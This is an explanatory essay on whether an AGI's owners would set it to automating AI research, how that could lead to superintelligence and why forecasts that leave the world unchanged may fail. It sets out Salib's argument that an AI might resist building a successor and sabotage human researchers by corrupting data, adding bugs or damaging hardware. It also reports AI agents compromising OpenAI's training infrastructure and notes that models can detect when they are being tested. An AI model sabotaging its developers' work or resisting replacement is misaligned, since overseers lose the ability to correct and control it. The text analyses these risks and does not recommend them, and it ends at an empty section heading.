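# Would AGI be used to build superintelligence, and can the rest of the world be assumed to stay the same?

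## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly every mental task at the level of a skilled human. Many forecasts of what AGI would do add it to the present-day world and leave companies, governments, software and weapons unchanged. Critics of these forecasts claim that people who had an AGI would use it to build stronger AI and to do security work. They also claim that a scenario that adds AGI and changes nothing else is incoherent.

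Suppose a company has finished an AGI. It runs in one laboratory, on machines the company already owns, while hospitals, banks and armies still use the same software as last year. The owners could rent the system out to answer letters, or have it look for new drugs. But it can also do the jobs of the people who built it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides those jobs roughly in two. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes and fix bugs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. The AGI could do both kinds of work. It could also search the company's network for weaknesses, which matter more now that the company's most valuable possession is a file an intruder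 could copy.

By the end of the month, the laboratory may have better AI than it started with, and the company and its rivals may have changed how they protect themselves. A forecaster who assumes the original system is still answering letters should explain why none of this happened.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Writers draw the line between this and human-level AI in different places. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses three levels: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. AGI as defined above is somewhat higher than the first level, because it has to match skilled people rather than average ones. Even if it only equalled a skilled human at each task, it would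 have a broader range of skills than anyone alive, because no single person is a skilled chemist, lawyer, programmer and translator.

Compute is the computing power used to train AI, run it and test research ideas. These uses draw on the same chips, so the more chips an owner uses to serve an AGI to paying customers, the fewer are left for research.

AI research automation is the use of AI to do the research and engineering that make AI systems more capable. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that speeds up this work, from help with code to a process that AI systems run from end to end. Recursive self-improvement is the narrower case in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, generation after generation. In *When AI builds itself*, the developer Anthropic applies the term only to a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously. Anthropic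 added that AI had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. An engineer who asks a model to find a bug in training code is automating a little AI research, but this need not lead to recursive self-improvement.

The "self" in the phrase can mislead. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that improvement can be recursive without any machine rewriting its own code. A research process is also recursive if it uses many specialised AI tools and some of them help make better ones.

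### From one model to a large workforce

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these parameters. Developers usually train a language model by starting with random values and having the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. The training software measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. In later rounds, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the software adjusts the parameters to make answers like the good ones more likely. At the end, the developers save the parameters in a file.

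Running the model means loading that file onto chips and giving it a task. A second copy needs only more chips, not more training, and can work on a different task. Human skill does not spread this way, since a second surgeon needs as many years of training as the first.

Some arithmetic gives the scale. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. As a rule of thumb, a model of the standard design needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process one token when it runs, and about 6N in training, because the software also has to work out the adjustment to each parameter. Training therefore takes about 6ND operations. If the same chips then spend the same length of time running the finished model, at the same efficiency, they can process

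6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens.

Suppose D is 20 trillion and training lasted 100 days. Over the next 100 days, the chips could process 60 trillion tokens, or 600 billion a day. If a person's working day of reading, thinking and writing comes to a million tokens, the company has the equivalent of 600,000 workers as soon as training ends. The real number could be far lower, because chips often run models less efficiently than they train them and a hard problem may use many millions of tokens. But even a hundredth of that number would be equivalent to 6,000 full-time researchers.

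Drexler also separates development from use, since developers can put far more data, computation and time into making a system than it needs to perform a typical service. Chalmers notes that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, wrote in 1985 about a "population explosion" of artificial AI researchers. Growth in numbers, growth in intelligence and growth in speed are three different things. An AGI that never beat a skilled human at any single task could still give its owners more researchers than they could hire. It is less clear how much more research they would get, because all the copies would share a limited supply of compute for testing their ideas.

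### Good's argument of 1965

The standard source for the idea that AI would lead to better AI is the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good argued as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
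3. So an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines".
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Many quotations of Good drop the condition he attached to the last step, which holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The blog Planned Obsolescence quotes the sentence in full.

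Step 3 needs further support, because a machine that designs better than humans do is not obviously able to design something better than itself. Chalmers argues that a machine more intelligent than humans should be able to design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it is one of the machines that humans can design, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. For this to lead to an explosion, each successor must also be able to design a machine more intelligent than itself. This assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Chalmers regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack, since each gain might be smaller than the one before.

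Good also starts from a more capable machine than the laboratory scenario does. An ultraintelligent machine is already a superintelligence, whereas an AGI only matches skilled people. Chalmers covers this gap with a separate premise, that AI somewhat above the human level would follow soon after AI at the human level. The argument for this premise is that developers can usually extend the method that produced a system. If they used machine learning, they can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. A computer emulation of a human brain would be an exception, because beyond a certain point, improving the emulation only makes it a closer copy of the brain.

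Drexler's argument for the research loop does not require a superhuman machine. Suppose that advances in AI allow the step-by-step automation of all human tasks, a premise close to the definition of AGI. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so advances in AI allow the automation of those parts too. The loop could also begin well short of AGI. A Planned Obsolescence post, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, describes researchers who hand over a few simple tasks to the models they have, build the next generation a little faster, hand over more to that generation, and so on. AI would then already have sped up the field by the time the first AGI arrived.

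Good writes that the machine "could" design better machines and, in the same sentence, that an explosion "would" follow. The step from "could" to "would" relies on an unstated assumption that somebody has the machine do this work, or that the machine does it unprompted. Chalmers makes the assumption explicit. He argues that a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows if each one does what it is capable of, and he attaches the phrase "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. It could be a circumstance, such as a war or a shortage of resources, or a matter of motivation, since people may not want to build the next machine or may act to prevent it. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though far from certain.

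Good had little doubt that people would go ahead. He began the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he predicted there that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. In a passage quoted in organism.earth's collection, he also judged it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. These are forecasts about people and engineering, and the last one was wrong. The five steps don't depend on them. A company with an AGI that could improve AI might still sell its services, lock it away, or obey a law against using it for research.

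### Two claims

The critics make two claims. The first is that people who had an AGI would use it to build stronger AI and to do security work, which fills a gap in Good's argument. The second is that a scenario is incoherent if it relies on the unchanged-world assumption, the premise that AGI arrives while technology, institutions and other actors stay as they are today. The critics argue that whatever led to AGI, or followed from it, would have changed other things too.

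The claim about conduct is one reason to accept the claim about scenarios. If the owners spend the first month using thousands of copies to improve AI and defend networks, technology has changed, and rivals who learn of it will respond. This counts against the later parts of an unchanged-world scenario, but not against its opening day. An objection to the opening day has to rest on the weaker systems that came before the AGI and what people had been doing with them. Toner and colleagues found that leading AI companies already use their best models, often before releasing them to the public, to build better ones.

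Each claim could also be true without the other. If governments forbade the use of AGI for AI research or security work and every owner complied, the claim about conduct would be false. But offices and ministries would still contain years' worth of nearly human-level systems, and a ban that everyone obeys would itself be a large departure from the present. Alternatively, the company could set its AGI to research in secret. Toner and colleagues describe how research inside AI companies could speed up enormously while almost nothing shows outside until the resulting systems start to operate there. The owners would then be doing what the claim about conduct predicts, while a forecaster who described the outside world as unchanged would be roughly right for a time.

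### Three questions

Arguments on this subject often run together questions that call for different evidence:

- **Would the owners put an AGI to AI research?** This depends on motives, costs and permission. Plans that companies have already made are relevant evidence, and Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and others were racing to automate AI research.
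- **Would the research succeed?** This depends on how hard the next improvements are to find. Among the possibilities that Toner and colleagues set out is a "fizzle", in which AI does more and more of the research and capabilities level off anyway.
- **Would the world have changed before the research or during it?** This depends on what earlier systems did outside the laboratory and how quickly others took them up. The participants in Toner's workshop disagreed about how far skill at AI research carries over to fields such as manufacturing or biomedicine, where a system may need new data or slow trial and error.

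A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. A company might devote its whole AGI to research and find little, while ordinary products built on older models transform the economy. Or the research might succeed within weeks. That would be strong evidence that AGI leads to superintelligence, and it would also leave hospitals, armies and legislatures little time to change, so a forecast that assumed they stayed the same would be more accurate. The same questions apply to security work, where an AGI's owner might try to secure every important system and run out of time or cooperation.

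The objection to unchanged-world scenarios is older than the current generation of AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised it against popular predictions in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), and the magazine Inverse illustrated his point with films in which a character chats with a brilliant robot in a world almost identical to ours. Drexler directed it at research on AI risk, which had commonly imagined AGI in a world without other strong AI. In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, raised it against *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had released that April. He objected that the leading AI in the scenario advances rapidly while everyone else's capabilities stay roughly where they were.

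## Whether the owners of an AGI would set it to AI research

Good's argument works only if somebody uses the machine to design other machines. A company that had just finished an AGI would have commercial reasons to do this, and the leading developers announced plans to automate their own research before any of them had an AGI. But the company might not do it, because selling the AGI's labour might earn more, the AGI might refuse, the owners might fear losing control of what they build, or a law might forbid it.

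### Why AI research would be an early use

An AGI could do AI research almost entirely on computers. If it thinks of a better training method, it can write the code, train a small model and look at the result, all on chips the company already owns. In drug research, chemists would have to make the compounds it designs, and doctors would have to test them on patients.

Software can often score the results of AI research. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, notes that benchmarks for coding, mathematics and reasoning give an automated researcher a graded signal to work towards. Anthropic, for instance, gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Timing the code is enough to tell whether an attempt worked, so failed attempts do little harm. *Will explosive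 growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts research, where the best ideas matter far more than the number of bad ones, with surgery, which must be reliable every time.

The post gives further reasons to expect early automation of AI research. AI researchers earn high salaries, so replacing them could save money even if the first AGI workers were expensive to run. Regulators place few limits on AI research. The companies know this job better than any other, and they can train AI on their private records of it, such as the history of their code. They can also start using an AGI in their own laboratories at once, whereas they would have to persuade hospitals or banks to adopt it.

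### Selling the AGI's labour or using it

In a hypothetical example, two firms each own 100,000 chips, which they can divide between research and sales. Each chip runs one AGI worker, and customers pay $200 a day for a worker. A firm that sells all its labour earns $600 million in a 30-day month, or $14.4 billion over two years.

Suppose one firm instead uses half its chips for research for the first six months, and this doubles the efficiency of its software, so that each chip can then run two workers. It earns $1.8 billion in those six months instead of $3.6 billion. If the price stays at $200, it then earns $1.2 billion a month for the remaining 18 months, for a two-year total of $23.4 billion. At that price, even a 17% gain in efficiency would recover the earnings lost to research.

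The price may fall, however, when there is more labour for sale. Suppose that after the first six months customers spend a fixed $1.2 billion a month, which the two firms share in proportion to the workers they supply. The firm's revenue over two years, in billions of dollars, then depends on what its rival does:

| | Rival only sells | Rival does research |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm only sells** | 14.4 | 10.8 |
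| **Firm does research** | 16.2 | 12.6 |

The firm earns $1.8 billion more by doing research, whatever its rival does. Yet if both do research, each earns less than if both had only sold. The table's figures also depend on the research succeeding. If it fails, the firm is $1.8 billion worse off than if it had only sold, so research is worth trying only if it is more likely to succeed than fail.

Real research might also make the AGI more capable, which would open up markets the original could not serve, and the firm could assign its extra workers to a second round of research. Both would make research more attractive. But a firm that depends on investors might not be able to operate on half its income for six months.

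*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 17 of 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The 25 were those who agreed to take part out of 182 invited, and the interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so earlier, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

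Twenty participants gave a clear view on whether companies would publicly release a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on what governments did. The most common argument for keeping it internal, which came up in 12 interviews, was that releasing it would help competitors. Participants raised the shortage of compute in ten interviews. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries.

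The most common argument on the other side was about money. A start-up founder said that the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. A researcher at a leading company saw "vast incentives" for AI companies to trade with the rest of the world, because they know so little about other fields.

A company can both sell an AGI's work and use it for AI research, and one participant expected developers to keep their largest model for themselves and sell cheaper ones trained from it. Developers already give up some sales for research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the median researcher there was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth by usage were using more than $7,000 worth.

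Field and colleagues also asked about an intelligence explosion, which they defined as AI developing ever better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject, whereas some academics said raising it could damage a career. Sceptics pointed out that companies gain from exaggerating what their systems can do.

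The sample was small and far from random. The interviewers found ten of the participants through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations, and seven because they had published on the subject. They used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort the transcripts into the categories they counted. The participants' reasons are therefore more useful than the exact totals.

### Plans and what became of them

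In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was plausible that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, a research intern. It defined this as a system that does clearly specified research under human direction and can handle jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to train or release a model. OpenAI reported strong progress towards the second goal. It hoped that automated research would make advanced AI cheaper, help to align AI systems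 with human intentions and produce defences against dangerous ones.

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this was speeding up its work. It also described a future in which progress stalls, perhaps because more data and compute do not produce good research judgement, but thought this unlikely. In May 2026, its co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, a figure that Lermen quotes.

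Investors have also backed companies founded for this purpose. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, started Recursive Superintelligence in early 2026 to build AI that improves itself. SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) reported that it launched that May with $650 million in funding, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Its backers included venture arms of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. It had fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). In July the company agreed to spend $410 million over several years on computing from Amazon Web Services, according to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026).

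Announcements like these help companies attract money and staff, so they may overstate how close the goal is, but they are better evidence of what the companies intend. A start-up with nothing to sell committed the equivalent of nearly two-thirds of its launch funding to computing, and OpenAI publicly announced what it would try to build almost a year before it reported building it.

### Automation piece by piece

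In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler describes how AI research can be automated without anyone ever deciding to assign it to one AGI. For example, training a neural network requires gradients, which determine which way to shift each parameter. Researchers used to derive these by hand for each family of models. Then the software library Theano and its successors automated the mathematics, and many more people could build neural networks.

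Later tools took over other tasks, such as searching for good hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. Better search methods often need a tenth or less of the computation required to try every combination on a grid. Other tools search for new network designs or write the low-level programs that run on the chips. Drexler uses the phrase "automation accelerates automation" because many of these tools are themselves AI systems, so the research they speed up also improves them.

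Drexler argues that relieving one bottleneck speeds up research only a little, while relieving all of them would revolutionise it. No single tool would need general intelligence. Coordinating the tools is one more task to automate, and a set of specialised systems could be general as a whole. People would stay involved for as long as some tasks need them, and no system would have to rewrite itself.

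If Drexler is right, the owners of the first AGI would already be using AI throughout their research, so using the AGI there too would be a small step. They might still decide against it if the AGI seemed much more dangerous than their earlier tools, but they would have to make a deliberate exception to their established way of working.

### The case for automating everything else

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that advanced AI is better used for ordinary work than for research and development (R&D). Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett estimate that private and public R&D together contributed about 0.4 percentage points of this, or a fifth, while investment in equipment and other capital contributed about half. Employers spend about 20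 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is far more to gain from automating other work.

Erdil and Barnett add that much of the value of a firm's research goes to others. They also think that research is harder to automate than it looks. Of 14 tasks listed for medical scientists in an American occupational survey, they judged AI able to do only six by abstract reasoning alone. The others required things like laboratory work, specialised equipment or coordination with other people. AI that could take over such a job completely could also take over most other jobs, and would earn more in them. They therefore expect AI companies to make more money from automating ordinary office work than from building brilliant research assistants.

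This may well be right about where most of the economic value will come from, but it is weaker as a prediction of what an AGI's owner would do. The figures for R&D cover everything from drug trials to car design, not just AI research. A developer that makes its own model more efficient gets more out of every chip it runs, at least until rivals copy the method. The order in which AI takes over different jobs matters before AGI arrives, but an AGI can by definition do both kinds of work, so its owner could rent out most of its AGI workers and still keep a large research staff.

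Erdil and Barnett also doubt that automated AI research would get far without more compute for experiments, but that doubt is about whether the research would succeed, not whether an AGI's owners would try it. They accept that a technology used only to automate R&D would be highly valuable.

Other writers expect AI companies to favour research even before AGI. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that the companies' best people will focus on abilities that speed up AI research. For a year or two, publicly available models would perform well below their potential in unrelated work, and teachers or novelists would later feel the change more suddenly than researchers. The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that governments would also put research in strategic fields such as AI, chip design and military technology ahead of consumer welfare. Its author defers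 to Epoch AI to some extent, but still thinks it more likely than not that automated AI research will matter most.

Erdil and Barnett expect waves of automation to reshape labour markets and public opinion well before AI has its most dramatic effects. If they are right, the unchanged-world assumption still fails, because earlier systems would have transformed the economy before an AGI arrived, whatever its owners then did with it.

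### An AGI that declines

An AGI set to AI research might not cooperate. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor that people have to fear superintelligence. The successor might have different goals and be better at pursuing them.

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, imagines an AI that developers train by rewarding it for making paper clips. Because bending metal keeps earning the reward, the AI comes to value bending metal for its own sake. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and have observed it in experiments. In one that Salib describes, an AI learned to open chests in a simulated world where opening each chest used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers put the AI somewhere with twice as many keys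 as chests, it still collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest.

Suppose the metal-bending AI trains a successor with the same reward. The successor may discover that casting paper clips is more efficient and come to value casting. This would be a disaster for the first AI, which would have a stronger rival for the same metal. To prevent it, the first AI would have to align the successor, or make sure that it shares the first AI's goals. It would face the same problem as human researchers, because those goals are spread across billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

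Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which three abilities appear: recognising the danger, improving AI, and aligning the improved version. Salib thinks they are most likely to appear in that order, because most people can understand the danger, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI at roughly human level would therefore see the danger before it could remove it, and would prefer to wait. Progress would level off at that point, "at least if AIs have their way". An AI that had solved alignment first would improve itself without pausing. But that is likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI, in which case people would probably soon solve it themselves.

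The argument applies best to an AI that has lasting goals and is free to act on them. Salib excludes narrow systems that people use as tools to improve AI and that have no model of their own goals. Such tools could do much of the research Drexler describes. Even an AI with goals might accept some improvements, since more efficient code or faster chips would not change its parameters. Salib replies that running much faster could change an AI's priorities, and that extra copies would be competitors if each valued only its own output. Both seem less of a threat to the AI than a newly trained successor.

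*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, starts from similar premises but argues the opposite, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Both considerations could apply to the same AI, and which one outweighed the other would depend on how confident the AI was that a successor would keep its goals.

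An AGI's owners would also influence whether it did AI research. Salib concedes that people might keep building stronger AI without the AI's help, and suggests that AIs could stop them by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. A company that noticed this would probably retrain the system or switch to one that did the work. Competition would favour systems willing to do the research, including any that did not care whether their successors shared their goals.

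Experience so far gives the argument little support. Salib noted that GPT-4 could easily explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one, but did not yet seem very good at AI research. By 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were much better at research, and staff at both companies were giving them more of it. But people chose most of the problems those models worked on, so their work is weak evidence of how a more independent AGI would behave.

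### Owners who fear losing control

An owner might share Salib's worry about the successor. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people working full-time could read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one part in 10,000, and would have to rely on AI-written summaries for the rest.

Lermen also expects automation to speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. A benchmark can measure whether a model writes better code, but measuring whether it is honest or would accept correction is much harder, and models can often detect when they are being tested. An owner who used the same number of AGI workers for both kinds of research could therefore fall further behind on alignment every month.

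Developers acknowledge the danger. Twenty of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, but it also gave safety as a reason to continue, arguing that an automated AI researcher could work on alignment too. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called the project "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" and said that developers were pursuing it anyway.

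Fear might not stop the firms, as a small change to the invented example shows. Suppose each firm puts its expected loss from a dangerous successor at $3 billion, and the danger arises as soon as either firm does the research. If the rival only sells, the firm would get 16.2 − 3 = $13.2 billion from research and $14.4 billion from selling, so it holds back. If the rival does research, the firm faces the danger anyway. It would get 12.6 − 3 = $9.6 billion by joining in and 10.8 − 3 = $7.8 billion by holding back, so it joins in. Each firm would therefore hold back if it were sure the other would too, but not if it knew the other would do the research.

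Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan. Salib suggests AI development may have this structure. If so, it would be somewhat easier to stop than an arms race in which each side gains by going ahead whatever the other does, but the parties would still need good reason to trust one another.

### Pauses, agreements and laws

Anthropic's policy changes in 2026 fit this pattern. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing if a model was about to reach a new level of capability and the required safety measures were not ready (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. It argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, "the developers with the weakest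 protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic Zvi wrote that Anthropic had basically given up hard commitments and would now rely on its own judgement of whether a release's benefits exceeded its risks. Zvi still thought that dropping the commitments openly was more honest than silently breaking them later.

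In June Anthropic argued that the world would benefit if developers could "slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted by Scientific American. eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* reported that the company wanted a mechanism for developers to verify one another's compliance. According to Nolan, Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, agreed to stop under the same conditions. Nolan thought its competitors were unlikely to agree. She also noted that Anthropic had filed paperwork for a stock market listing the week before, and that some observers suspected it of stirring up hype. Anthropic gave up little by asking for a conditional pause, because it could keep working until the others agreed.

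OpenAI did stop some work on its own. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, it found early evidence that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities and moved work on that model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Its researchers mostly shifted their work to other models, and the extra computing they gave those models made up for about 85% of the drop.

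In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after disappointing safety tests. This was a commercial sacrifice, but a company can withhold a model from customers and still continue its research.

Companies that agree to slow down together may also face legal problems. That month, several leaders of AI companies backed a call to slow the technology down, Fortune reported. Within a week, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support was an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. Whether or not the claim has merit, the prospect of more such suits could discourage companies from arranging a pause without a government's approval.

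A government could also impose limits itself. The United States showed in June 2026 that it could act quickly, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reported that the order cited undefined national security concerns. The order restricted who could use the models, and a government worried about military rivals might do the same while encouraging AI research.

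A ban on using AI to improve AI would be harder to write and enforce. Participants in Field and colleagues' study disagreed about red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. Another thought that checking compliance would be "a nightmare". Almost all favoured rules that would make the companies' work more visible, such as compulsory reports on how far they have automated AI research.

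If Drexler's account is right, a law against AI research would be even harder to enforce, because it would have to separate forbidden research from the ordinary software tools that already speed it up. Inspectors would also have to check what a company's chips are being used for, since the same chips can serve customers one day and train a successor the next.

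## How automated research could lead to superintelligence, and where it could stall

Suppose the owners of an AGI use it for AI research and nobody stops them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop they would start, in which better AI acts as a larger research workforce and builds still better AI. Such a loop does not guarantee an explosion. Chip designers have long used computers to design better chips, which then run better design software, and no explosion has followed. The outcome depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next one quicker or slower.

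### A model of the loop

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of compute. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let L be the amount of research labour. A standard economic model of research, which Charles Jones published in 1995, relates the two:

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but λ may be lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate the same staff can achieve.

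While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress now speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The slowdown comes from the diminishing gains that Chalmers saw as the weak point of Good's argument.

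For example, suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, roughly the recent pace according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report on software progress with hardware held fixed. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
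| Second | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Third | 4.5 months | 7.9 months |
| Tenth | 1.7 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten together | 35 months | 121 months |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. The doubling times therefore add up to a finite total of 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. Efficiency still rises without limit, but a thousandfold gain takes ten years, compared with three at r = 1.2.

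Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7, but a huge new AI workforce has already cut the first doubling to a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in under a year. (Forethought holds λ at 1 and varies β, which makes the slowdown somewhat steeper than in the table.)

The predicted slowdown is also based on the assumption that nobody adds chips. At r = 0.8, doubling the stock of chips every two years would provide just enough extra labour to keep the doubling time at six months.

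A thousandfold gain in efficiency would not by itself amount to superintelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that models of this kind describe an explosion of labour, in which a company could run a thousand times as many AI researchers, none of them cleverer than the first. To get cleverer ones, it would have to use some of the gain for training. In an example from Forethought, a developer with a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency could cut a training run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left to train a larger model.

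Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so this could plausibly turn more AGI into better AGI. But the equation does not show how many doublings separate a skilled human from a superintelligence. Ord sees modelling an actual intelligence explosion as an important gap.

### Why the curve would bend before month 46

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. A fixed set of chips can do only so much, however good the software. As software approached that limit, r would fall below 1 and eventually to zero. Progress would then follow an S-curve, with the acceleration as its steep part.

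Nobody knows how far AI can improve before it reaches a limit. Forethought argues that the limit is probably well above the level of the first systems able to automate AI research. Developers will most likely train those systems with far more computation than a human brain uses by adulthood, which suggests that much better learning methods exist.

Ord points out that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas a new system cannot help with research until it is built. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and shows that efficiency can reach infinity by a fixed date only if this time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every trip takes at least a month, only a finite number fit in before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so efficiency stays finite.

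Solomonoff's 1985 model, which Ord retells, meets the condition. In it, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the intervals add up to four years. But the later doublings would have to take less than a day, and a chip factory cannot start making a new design that quickly.

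In the example with r = 1.2, efficiency would have risen 32-fold after about 23 months, and each further doubling would take less than three months. If each new model needed three months of training, the smooth curve would become unreliable at about that point. With one-month training runs, it could stay reliable until about month 39, when efficiency would have risen 8,000-fold.

Progress might not slow even then, because each new generation could be a bigger improvement than the last. Ord finds that growth can stay faster than exponential indefinitely even if the generation time is fixed. Developers could also shorten training runs, or rely more on improvements that need little training, such as better prompts and better software around the model. Long training runs therefore rule out the infinite limit, but a very large gain within a few years remains possible.

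### Estimates of r

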